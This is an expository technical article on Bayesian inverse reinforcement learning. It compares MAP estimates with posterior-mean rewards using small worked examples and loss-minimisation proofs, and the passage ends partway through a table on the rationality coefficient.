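# MAP estimates and posterior-mean rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

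## From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent pursues from its behaviour and a model of its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is useful where nobody can write the reward down. For example, a driver can show good driving far more easily than she can state how many seconds of delay a smoother lane change is worth. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, but Kalman had formulated essentially the same one in 1964 under the name of inverse optimal control, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

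Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced Bayesian IRL, which instead returns a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent may be pursuing. To act on this distribution, a learner usually reduces it to one reward function, either the mean or the most probable one (the MAP estimate). Researchers have disagreed since 2011 about which to use.

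### Decisions, values and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, though many papers, including Ramachandran and Amir's, use rewards that depend only on the state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

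Suppose a person spends an afternoon in a flat with a kitchen and a balcony. Each hour she receives a reward, k in the kitchen or b on the balcony, and then either stays or changes rooms. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An observer sees her move from the kitchen to the balcony and, an hour later, stay there.

A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state. Hers is to go to the balcony and remain. The value V_π(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect when she starts in s and follows π. On the balcony she collects b + 0.9b + 0.81b and so on, which sums to 10b. From the kitchen she collects k at once and the balcony's value one step later, k + 9b in all. The Q-value is the expected total when the agent takes some action a first, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on:

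Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_π(s′).

For example, if she stays in the kitchen for one more hour, her total is k + 0.9(k + 9b), or 1.9k + 8.1b. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a Q-value above the policy's value in that state. We write Q∗ for the Q-values of an optimal policy.

Large problems have too many states to infer a separate reward for each one. Researchers instead describe each state and action by a few features φ₁, …, φ_d, such as sunlight, noise and distance to the coffee machine. They assume the reward is linear in these features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a), so they only need to infer the weights w.

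### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The woman in the flat may enjoy the balcony and feel nothing about the kitchen (b = 1, k = 0), or dislike the kitchen and feel nothing about the balcony (b = 0, k = −1). She may also be indifferent between them (b = k = 5). A constant reward like this makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the all-zero reward, which is also constant, degenerate for that reason.

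The problem also arises outside degenerate cases. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the expert (the agent who provides the demonstrations) keeps returning to a state s₁, from which her action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of these three states explains the behaviour.

More demonstrations do not remove this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous when the observer has unlimited data and so knows the expert's policy perfectly. If the expert is optimal and the policy shows every optimal action, the observer learns which actions are best in each state but nothing about the size of the rewards. If the expert makes worse mistakes less often, the observer learns more, because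 the frequency of a mistake shows how much worse that action is. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each move from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state. The discounted sum of these additions along any path is −Φ of the starting state, which the expert's actions cannot affect. A constant Φ shifts all rewards by the same amount. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its expected reward the same, which is possible only where rewards depend on the next state.

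The ambiguity is harmless if the learner only wants an optimal policy for the same flat, because any reward with b above k will give one. But suppose the flat gains a study worth 0.5 an hour. A person with b = 1 and k = 0 stays on the balcony, while a person with b = 0 and k = −1 moves to the study. The two rewards fitted the old behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, which is when a learned reward has the greatest advantage over a copied policy.

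### The reward optimality region

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The derivation takes a few lines. Stack the values into a vector with one entry per state. Let R_π be the vector of rewards for the actions that π picks and T_π the matrix of transition probabilities under π; let R_a and T_a be the corresponding objects when the agent takes action a in every state. The value then satisfies

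V_π = R_π + γT_π V_π, and therefore V_π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π,

where I is the identity matrix and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The Q-values of action a are R_a + γT_a V_π. The policy is optimal exactly when these do not exceed V_π in any state, for any action:

R_a + γT_a(I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π ≤ (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π for every a.

The environment and the policy fix everything here except the rewards, and the rewards enter only through sums and multiplication by known numbers. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities in the reward, one for each state and action. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the list as a single matrix inequality and call the set of rewards that satisfy it the reward optimality region of π. When the reward depends on the state alone, R_a and R_π are the same vector R, and the condition shrinks to

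(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a,

a form that Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive step by step. With linear features the same inequalities hold for the weights w.

In the flat, the inequality for the kitchen is 1.9k + 8.1b ≤ k + 9b, which simplifies to k ≤ b. On the balcony, leaving has the Q-value 9.1b + 0.9k and staying has 10b, so the condition is again k ≤ b. The region is thus half of the plane of possible rewards, bounded by the line of constant rewards b = k.

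In general, the region is unbounded and convex. It is unbounded because collecting the reward terms on one side of each inequality leaves zero on the other, so any positive multiple of a reward in the region is also in the region. Convexity means that the average of any two rewards in the region is also in the region.

An algorithm that returns one reward needs a rule for choosing among these candidates. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that give a large difference in value between the expert's action and the next best one, and they penalized the total size of the rewards. Bayesian methods express such preferences in a prior.

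### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior P(R) is the probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir usually treat the reward of each state as an independent draw from the same distribution, and the choice of distribution depends on what the observer knows:

- A uniform prior gives equal density to every reward between −Rmax and Rmax, and suits an observer who knows only the range.
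- A Gaussian prior has density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and favours rewards near zero.
- A Laplacian prior has density proportional to exp(−|r|/τ). It has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, which suits problems where a few states matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a uniform prior over the box of allowed rewards gives unequal weight to the policies an expert may demonstrate, because the portion of the box that makes a policy optimal generally differs in volume from one policy to another. The observer also can't drop the bounds and weight all real-valued rewards equally, since the rewards that fit the demonstrations form an unbounded set and the integrals diverge.

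The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations under a given reward. Let D be the observed pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_n, a_n). Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise her reward and that her policy does not change over time, so the observations are independent once the reward is fixed. They also assume that she picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(βQ∗). Written out, this Boltzmann likelihood is

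P(D | R) = Πᵢ [ exp(βQ∗(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ_a exp(βQ∗(sᵢ, a; R)) ].

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions available in state sᵢ and makes their probabilities add up to 1. It depends on R, because Q∗ does, so it matters when comparing two rewards. In the flat, raising both b and k by 1 adds 10 to every Q-value. Without the denominator, the score of each observation would grow by a factor of exp(10β), even though the predicted behaviour would not change. Ramachandran and Amir include the denominator in one overall constant in their formula for the posterior. Choi and Kim, and more recently Bajgar and colleagues, write it out state by state.

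The rationality coefficient β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, sets how reliably the modelled expert picks the best action. In the flat, the probability that she leaves the kitchen works out as

1 / (1 + exp(−0.9β(b − k))),

and the probability that she then stays on the balcony is the same. With b − k = 1 that is 71 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. At β = 0 it is 50 per cent for any reward: the expert acts at random, and demonstrations carry no information. As β grows without limit she never errs, and a single suboptimal action suffices to rule a reward out. The scale of the rewards and β also trade off against each other, since doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. A statement about β therefore means little without a statement about the range of the rewards.

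Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the posterior, the distribution over reward functions after the demonstrations have been taken into account:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The full probability of a demonstration also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the reward, so they cancel when the posterior is normalized. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, it approaches the prior restricted to the reward optimality region, the set of rewards under which every demonstrated action is optimal. At intermediate values of β, rewards outside this region keep some probability because the expert may have chosen some actions by mistake.

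### Two estimates and two goals

The posterior mean is the average of all reward functions, with posterior probability as the weight:

R_mean = ∫ R P(R | D) dR.

The MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the single reward function with the highest posterior density:

R_MAP = argmax_R [ log P(D | R) + log P(R) ].

The posterior is rarely simple enough for its mean to be calculated exactly. Implementations usually approximate the mean by averaging samples drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution without computing its normalising constant.

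The gap between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean depends heavily on the prior. For the two observations in the flat with β = 1, a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each reward gives a MAP estimate at the limits of the prior, b = 1 and k = −1, because the likelihood rises with b − k. The posterior mean is about b = 0.24 and k = −0.24. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the MAP estimate is about b = 0.51 and k = −0.51, and the posterior mean is about b = 0.55 and k = −0.55. All four estimates give the balcony a higher reward than the kitchen and lead to the same policy.

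Whether the difference in the numbers matters depends on the observer's goal. Ramachandran and Amir separate two goals. In reward learning, the observer wants to know the reward function itself, as when a biologist asks what an animal values or a poker program models the quirks of a human opponent. The natural measure of error is the reward loss, the distance between the estimated and the true reward function. In apprenticeship learning, the observer uses the demonstrations to obtain a policy that performs well under the expert's unknown reward. The measure there is the policy loss, the value lost under the true reward by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one. If the woman's true rewards are b = 1 and k = −1, the estimate 0.24 and −0.24 has a considerable reward loss but no policy loss. An estimate can also be very close to each true reward and still reverse the order of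 the rooms.

Ramachandran and Amir favour the posterior mean for both goals. They prove that it minimises expected squared error in the reward and that the optimal policy for this mean reward minimises expected policy loss. They add that a MAP estimate is less representative when the posterior has several peaks, which they expect in IRL. Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that contradict the demonstrations, and that an optimal policy for the resulting reward can take actions the expert avoided. They propose the MAP estimate instead, search for it by gradient ascent, and argue that most earlier IRL algorithms already compute MAP estimates. Bajgar and colleagues are wary of point estimates in general, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and demonstrations are limited. They prefer to keep the whole posterior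 where the learner can use it.

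## Proofs that the posterior mean minimises expected loss

How good an estimate is depends on the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of estimated and true reward. The observer doesn't know the true reward, so the best she can do is minimise the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir base their case for the posterior mean on two results about expected loss: one for the reward loss, which is standard statistics, and one for the policy loss (their Theorem 3), which relies on the structure of MDPs.

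### Which estimate minimises which loss

Suppose an observer has watched a woman walk around town and is sure that she values exactly one place at 1 and everything else at 0. The place is the park with probability 0.4, the bakery with probability 0.3 and the bookshop with probability 0.3. The three candidate reward functions, with the places listed in that order, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

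The squared error ‖R − R̂‖² adds up the squared differences between the true reward R and the estimate R̂ over all states. Let m be the posterior mean. Splitting R − R̂ into (R − m) + (m − R̂) and expanding gives

E‖R − R̂‖² = E‖R − m‖² + 2(m − R̂)·E[R − m] + ‖m − R̂‖².

The middle term is zero because R − m averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on the estimate, and the last is smallest at R̂ = m, whatever the shape of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir cite a statistics textbook for this result. Their formula for the loss lacks the square, which must be a slip, because with a single unknown reward the unsquared distance is the absolute error, and the mean does not minimise that.

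The absolute error sums the sizes of the differences without squaring them. For a single state, raising the estimate slightly increases the error for every true reward below it and reduces the error equally for every true reward above it. The expected error is therefore smallest at the median, where half of the probability lies on each side. With several states, the observer can treat each one separately, so the best estimate is the vector of medians.

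The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct estimate and 1 for any other. Its expected value is the probability of being wrong, so the estimate that minimises it is the most probable candidate. With a finite set of candidates, this is exactly the MAP estimate, as *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (2012) notes.

For the walker, the expected losses work out as follows.

| Estimate | Reward (park, bakery, bookshop) | Squared error | Absolute error | Probability of being wrong |
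|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.66 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Median | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| MAP | (1, 0, 0) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.6 |

Each estimate is optimal only for its own loss. The median is the all-zero reward, although the observer is certain that the walker values something. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (2014) describes the same effect when the unknown is a probability distribution, where the vector of medians may not add up to 1. The mean cannot fail in this way because it is always a weighted average of the candidates. If all candidates lie in the reward optimality region of a given policy, their mean does too, because the region is convex.

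The same work points out that the posterior mean minimises expected loss for every Bregman divergence, not just squared error. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and squared error is the case where the convex function is the squared length.

### The MAP estimate as a limit

Most work on Bayesian IRL uses continuous rewards. Any single estimate then has probability zero of being exactly right, so every estimate has an expected zero-one loss of 1 and the loss can't be used to choose between them. The usual fix is to count an estimate as right if it lies within a distance ε of the truth. The best estimate is then the centre of the ball of radius ε that holds the most posterior probability. As ε shrinks, this centre should approach the point of highest posterior density. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives the result in this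 form and treats it as clear.

However, Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that it is false in general. Their counterexample is a continuous density on the real line whose only maximum, of height 1, is at zero. The density falls steeply on both sides of zero, but near every positive whole number n it has a plateau of height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and width about 2⁻ⁿ. For a radius of 1/8, the interval around zero has probability 0.167, while the interval around the plateau at n = 2 has probability at least 0.176. For smaller radii, the most probable intervals lie around narrower, higher plateaus further out. The best estimates therefore move towards infinity as ε shrinks, while the MAP estimate stays at zero.

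The limit can fail when the density has plateaus arbitrarily far away whose heights come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Bassett and Deride prove that if, for some level α, the set of points where the density exceeds α is bounded and has a nonempty interior, then every limit point of the best estimates is a MAP estimate. Every quasiconcave density meets this condition, including every log-concave density. A quasiconcave density has a single peak in the strict sense that, on the line segment between any two points, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points.

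Their condition holds for the usual models in Bayesian IRL, even when the posterior has several peaks. The Boltzmann likelihood is continuous in the reward and never exceeds 1. The posterior is zero outside a bounded box under a uniform prior, and falls to zero far from the origin under a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, so high-density regions are bounded in all three cases. The MAP estimate therefore does minimise an expected loss in the limit, but the loss is an odd one for IRL because it gives the same penalty to an estimate that misses the true reward by a hundredth and to one that reverses the order of every state.

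### Posteriors with several peaks

Ramachandran and Amir call a MAP estimate less representative of a posterior with several peaks, but they do not define "representative". One way to make the point precise is to compare a peak's height with the probability it contains. Suppose 10 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over an interval of width 0.05 and the other 90 per cent over a separate interval of width 1. The density is 2 in the narrow interval and 0.9 in the wide one. The MAP estimate therefore lies in the narrow interval, even though the true reward is nine times as likely to be in the wide one.

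The mean can be unrepresentative in another sense. If the posterior has two equally probable peaks at −1 and 1, the mean is 0, where there may be almost no probability. The mean still has the smallest expected squared error, but a biologist who wants one plausible account of what an animal values may reasonably prefer a peak.

Ramachandran and Amir also do not measure how often posteriors in IRL have several peaks. Their theorem about the speed of MCMC assumes a uniform prior and rewards of order at most 1/N, where N is the number of states. The bounds in its proof imply that the posterior density then varies by no more than a constant factor, however large N is. There may still be several peaks, but none can be much higher than the others.

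### Theorem 3 step by step

In apprenticeship learning, the relevant loss is the policy loss. For a starting state s and a true reward R, it is V∗(s, R) − V_π(s, R), or the regret at s. Ramachandran and Amir collect the regrets at all states in a vector and measure its size with a p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' p-th powers. This is the sum of the regrets when p = 1 and the ordinary length of the vector when p = 2, and it approaches the largest regret as p grows. They state in Theorem 3 that, for any probability distribution over rewards, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected policy loss for every p.

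The proof starts from the formula behind the reward optimality region, V_π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, for rewards that depend on the state alone. The row of the matrix (I − γT_π)⁻¹ for state s, which Ramachandran and Amir write as w(s, π), lists how often the agent can expect to visit each state when she starts in s, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ. The value is therefore a weighted sum of rewards:

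V_π(s, R) = w(s, π)·R.

In the flat, for example, a person who starts in the kitchen, then moves to the balcony and stays there, makes 1 discounted visit to the kitchen and 9 to the balcony. The value is therefore k + 9b, as before.

Next, take the average over the posterior. Since w(s, π) does not contain the reward, it can move outside the expectation:

E[V_π(s, R)] = E[w(s, π)·R] = w(s, π)·E[R].

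The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP whose reward is the posterior mean. This equality holds for every policy, so expected value and value under the mean reward rank policies in the same order. Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value at every s.

The expected regret at s is E[V∗(s, R)] − E[V_π(s, R)]. The best policy depends on R, so V∗ is not linear in R, but V∗ does not depend on the learner's policy π. The policy with the highest expected value at s therefore has the lowest expected regret at s. Summing over states proves the theorem for p = 1.

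By Theorem 3, a learner can minimise expected policy loss by averaging the rewards first and then solving a single MDP. This takes much less work than minimising the loss directly, which would require evaluating every policy under every plausible reward.

In the walker example, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean lead to different choices. Suppose the walker asks the observer to choose between a route through the park and one along the high street, past both the bakery and the bookshop. A route has a reward of 1 if it includes the place she values and 0 otherwise. The MAP estimate is the reward for the park, so an observer who relies on it chooses the park route, which has an expected reward of 0.4 under the posterior. Under the mean reward (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the park route is worth 0.4 and the high street 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so an observer who uses the mean chooses the high street.

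The MAP estimate does worse because it leaves out two less probable rewards that share the same best route. It also depends on how finely the observer divides the possibilities. If she had treated "values a shop on the high street" as one candidate with probability 0.6, the MAP estimate would have led to the high street too. Each route's expected payoff is the same under either description.

### The claim for every p

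The last line of Ramachandran and Amir's proof infers that a policy with the lowest expected regret at every state also has the lowest expected p-norm of regret for every p. This step is valid for p = 1 but fails for larger p.

Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, A and B, and two starting states. In each state the agent chooses action x or y, receives one reward and moves to a state where all rewards are zero. Under A, y gives 1 in both states and x gives 0. Under B, x gives 0.9 in state 1 and 1.1 in state 2, and y gives 0 in both. The mean rewards are 0.45 for x and 0.5 for y in state 1, and 0.55 for x and 0.5 for y in state 2. The optimal policy for the mean reward takes y in state 1 and x in state 2.

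| Action in state 1, state 2 | Regrets under A | Regrets under B | Expected 1-norm | Expected 2-norm | Expected largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, x (optimal for the mean) | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| x, x | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| y, y | 0, 0 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| x, y | 1, 0 | 0, 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The mean policy has the lowest expected sum of regrets but not the lowest expected 2-norm. Two regrets of 1 under the same reward form a vector of length 1.41, whereas the same two regrets under different rewards form two vectors of length 1. Concentrating mistakes on one of the two rewards can therefore lower the expected 2-norm, and the expected regret at each state does not show whether a policy does this. The expected norm of a random vector generally differs from the norm of its expectation, and Ramachandran and Amir's argument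 applies only to the norm of the expectation.

There appears to be no published correction. The error only slightly weakens the case for the mean, because an agent starts in one state at a time. Her expected regret is therefore an average over starting states, and the argument for p = 1 applies to that average whatever the weights. Ramachandran and Amir use the 1-norm in their own experiments. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, also sum the regrets over states when they evaluate policies, but they define how close to optimal a demonstrated policy is by its largest regret over all states. Theorem 3 would not justify the mean for a learner who wanted to minimise that largest regret.

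Later versions of the theorem concern expected return or expected regret and avoid the problem. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for an observer who can place the expert in different environments. Since the value is linear in the reward, the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises expected regret under any given transition function. The observer can therefore keep the mean reward when the environment changes, but must compute a new policy from it. The paper adds the corollary that if this minimal regret is zero in every available environment, the mean reward yields policies that are optimal for every reward the observer still considers possible.

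*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from finite sets of states to compact ones, which are closed and bounded sets such as the possible positions of a robot arm, with continuous reward functions. The method trains a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples whose true rewards are known. The proof combines Ramachandran and Amir's two results. Training minimises squared error, so the predictions converge to the posterior mean as the data grow. Value is linear in the reward, so the expected return of the optimal policies for these predictions approaches the maximum under the posterior. The proof assumes that training finds the global minimum of the error and that the model family contains the posterior mean, neither of which is certain in practice.

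### The scale of the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying the mean reward by a positive constant does not change the optimal policies. But multiplying the candidate rewards by different constants before averaging them can change the optimal policies.

Suppose the walker would value the park at 2 if it is what she likes, while the bakery and the bookshop remain at 1. Each of the three candidates still has the same best route and the same probability (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3). But the mean reward is now (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), so the park route beats the high street by 0.8 to 0.6. The mean reward favours the park route whenever the value of the park exceeds 1.5. The MAP estimate leads to the park in either case, because with a finite set of candidates it depends only on their probabilities.

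This is what minimising expected loss should do if the scales are meaningful. A mistake about the park loses twice as much reward when she enjoys it twice as much. But the demonstrations may carry no information about scale. An expert who always acts optimally behaves the same way under every positive multiple of her reward. The prior alone then determines the relative scale of the candidates and, in cases like this one, the policy. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the expert's mistakes do provide evidence about scale, but only if the observer knows β.

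Other ambiguities in the reward cause less trouble. Adding a constant to one candidate changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. Potential shaping also preserves these differences, because it changes the value of every policy at a state s by −Φ(s). The observer can therefore choose a different constant or Φ for each candidate without changing which policy is optimal for the mean reward.

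Ramachandran and Amir defend the assumption of small rewards in their MCMC theorem by noting that a user can compute the mean with small rewards and scale it up afterwards. This restores the size of the rewards but not the original posterior. Shrinking the range of the rewards by a factor of N while β stays fixed is equivalent to keeping the range and dividing β by N. The model then describes a much less reliable expert, and the posterior stays closer to the prior.

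### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3 applies to a given distribution over rewards. Whether the mean policy performs well for the actual expert depends on whether that distribution is right, which depends on the prior, the transition probabilities and the model of how the expert chooses actions. Schwarzer and colleagues review several results on wrong models of behaviour. In one, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model leads to the correct optimal policies in the limit of unlimited data only if the expert takes optimal actions most often. In another, Hong and colleagues show that with continuous actions, even tiny errors in the model can produce enormous errors in the inferred reward.

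If the estimated mean reward is within ε of the exact posterior mean in every state, the estimated value of any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the discounted visits w(s, π) sum to 1/(1 − γ) over all states. A policy that is optimal for the estimated mean therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in expected value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

The theorem also assumes that the learner is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average outcome. A risk-averse learner may accept a lower average to get a better result under the least favourable rewards. Nor does the theorem imply that the learner will act as the expert did. Choi and Kim base their objection on this point and illustrate it with a chain of five states, though they accept that the mean minimises expected squared error.

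Finally, the learner must not receive any further information about the reward while she acts, because the policies in Theorem 3 map states to actions and cannot respond to new evidence. Suppose the learner could ask which place the walker likes, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking and then taking the right route yields 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the high street. A learner who maximises the mean reward would never ask, because she values the park route at 0.4 and the high street at 0.6 whatever the answer, so by asking she would only lose 0.1.

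### The restatement in cooperative IRL

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make this last condition explicit in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They model a human and a robot as two players who both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. In their version of apprenticeship learning, the human and the robot take turns during a learning phase. The robot then acts alone during a deployment phase and gets no more evidence about θ. They state, as an extension of Ramachandran and Amir's result, that the robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase maximises reward for the mean θ under its belief.

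Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1 and all values equally likely at first. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

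In this case the robot would make staples for any θ that it still considers possible. The choice of estimate matters more if the human makes one of each. The posterior is then uniform between 1/3 and 2/3, and every value in that range is a MAP estimate. A robot that happens to pick θ = 1/3 makes 90 staples, with an expected worth of 45. A robot that uses the mean, 1/2, makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 for certain.

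Ramachandran and Amir average the reward, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues average the parameter in their restatement. The two agree in the workshop because the reward is linear in θ, but with a nonlinear reward the robot has to average the reward itself. Suppose one action has reward θ² and another has reward 0.3, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. At the mean θ of 0.5, the first action's reward is 0.25, so a robot that averaged the parameter would reject it, even though its expected reward is 1/3.

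In the full game, where the robot can still learn, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend on the current state and its whole belief about θ. The mean alone is no longer enough in general. They also show that a human who anticipates how the robot learns may do better by not demonstrating optimally. An expert who considers only her own two items makes one of each only at θ = 0.5. But at θ = 0.49, making one of each gives only 0.02 less reward than making two staples. It also leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each gives a higher total reward for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. If the robot continues to assume that the human demonstrates optimally, it will conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, and its posterior will be wrong.

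## Constructed examples in which the mean reward contradicts the expert

By Theorem 3, a learner who follows the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward does best on average over the posterior, but she may still take actions that the expert would not. This is Choi and Kim's main argument against the mean, and they illustrate it with a problem small enough to check by hand.

The Boltzmann likelihood leaves some posterior density on the infinitely many rewards that make some of the demonstrated actions suboptimal. Together, these rewards can move the mean outside the reward optimality region, and an optimal policy for the mean then contradicts the demonstrations. The MAP estimate is the single reward with the highest posterior density, so rewards with lower density don't affect it, however many there are. Choi and Kim therefore call it more robust.

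### The five-state chain

In one example, five states s₁ to s₅ stand in a row. Action a₁ moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one state to the left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always returns the agent to s₁. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, and the optimal policy is to choose a₁ in every state. The learner knows that the reward is 0 in s₂, s₃ and s₄, and has to estimate x = R(s₁) and y = R(s₅), both between 0 and 1, from demonstrations that show a₁ in every state.

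Choi and Kim do not specify what happens when a₁ would carry the agent off the end of the chain. If she stays where she is, the values of the expert's policy satisfy

V(s₁) = x + 0.9[0.6V(s₂) + 0.4V(s₁)],

V(sᵢ) = 0.9[0.6V(sᵢ₊₁) + 0.4V(sᵢ₋₁)] for i = 2, 3 and 4,

V(s₅) = y + 0.9[0.6V(s₅) + 0.4V(s₄)].

Solving these gives V(s₁) = 2.74x + 1.87y. An agent that chooses a₂ in s₁ stays there forever and collects 10x. So a₁ is optimal in s₁ only if 2.74x + 1.87y ≥ 10x, which requires y to be at least 3.88 times x. The conditions for the other four states are weaker, so the reward optimality region is a thin triangle that covers 13 per cent of the unit square. The true reward, where y is 10 times x, lies well inside it.

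As the ratio falls below 3.88, a₂ becomes optimal in one state after another, starting from the left.

| Ratio y/x | States in which a₂ is optimal |
|---|---|
| above 3.88 | none |
| 3.09 to 3.88 | s₁ |
| 2.49 to 3.09 | s₁, s₂ |
| 1.67 to 2.49 | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| below 1.67 | all five |

Choi and Kim first use Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred on the true values 0.1 and 1. The posterior mean falls outside the region, and the optimal policy for it chooses a₂ in s₁. Under a uniform prior, the optimal policy for the mean chooses a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP estimate gives the expert's policy under both priors. The thresholds above imply that the ratio of the two mean rewards was between 3.09 and 3.88 under the Gaussian priors and between 2.49 and 3.09 under the uniform prior.

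The mistake substantially lowers the agent's expected return under the true reward. Starting in s₁, the agent can expect 2.14 if it follows the expert and 1.00 if it chooses a₂ there. Starting in s₂, it can expect 2.36 if it follows the expert, 1.77 if it chooses a₂ only in s₁, and 0.90 if it chooses a₂ in both states.

### How the priors favour the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim find it striking that the posterior mean leaves the region "although the prior mean is set to the true reward". But they also restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the prior's mode, its point of highest density, at the true reward but moves its mean. A Gaussian centred on 0.1 loses almost half of its probability below 0, and one centred on 1 loses exactly half above 1. The means of the truncated distributions are about 0.47 and 0.54. Their ratio is 1.15, so before any demonstrations the optimal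 policy for the mean chooses a₂ in all five states.

With no demonstrations, the MAP estimate would thus equal the true reward. Because y is already at its upper limit, demonstrations of a₁ can only push x below 0.1, which makes the expert's policy look even better. The Gaussian version of the example therefore could not have counted against the MAP estimate.

The uniform prior favors no reward over another, so the MAP estimate is the point of highest likelihood, which is the corner x = 0, y = 1. Lowering x makes a return to s₁ less attractive, and raising y makes s₅ more attractive. For any positive β, each change raises the probability of a₁ or leaves it unchanged in every state. The corner isn't the true reward, but it has the same optimal policy. The MAP estimate therefore has a real advantage here, because it reproduces the expert's policy even if the learner has no idea how reliable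 the expert is.

### The role of β

The position of the posterior mean depends on β, the rationality coefficient. Choi and Kim give no value for β in the main text of their 2011 paper. Their 2015 journal article, *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reuses the chain, again without giving a value, although it fixes β at 1 in its gridworld experiments.

The figures below show how much the value matters. They were computed by numerical integration over the unit square, assuming a uniform prior and one demonstration of a₁ in each state.

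| β | Posterior mean (x, y) | Posterior probability of the region | States in which the mean leads to a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 13% | all five |
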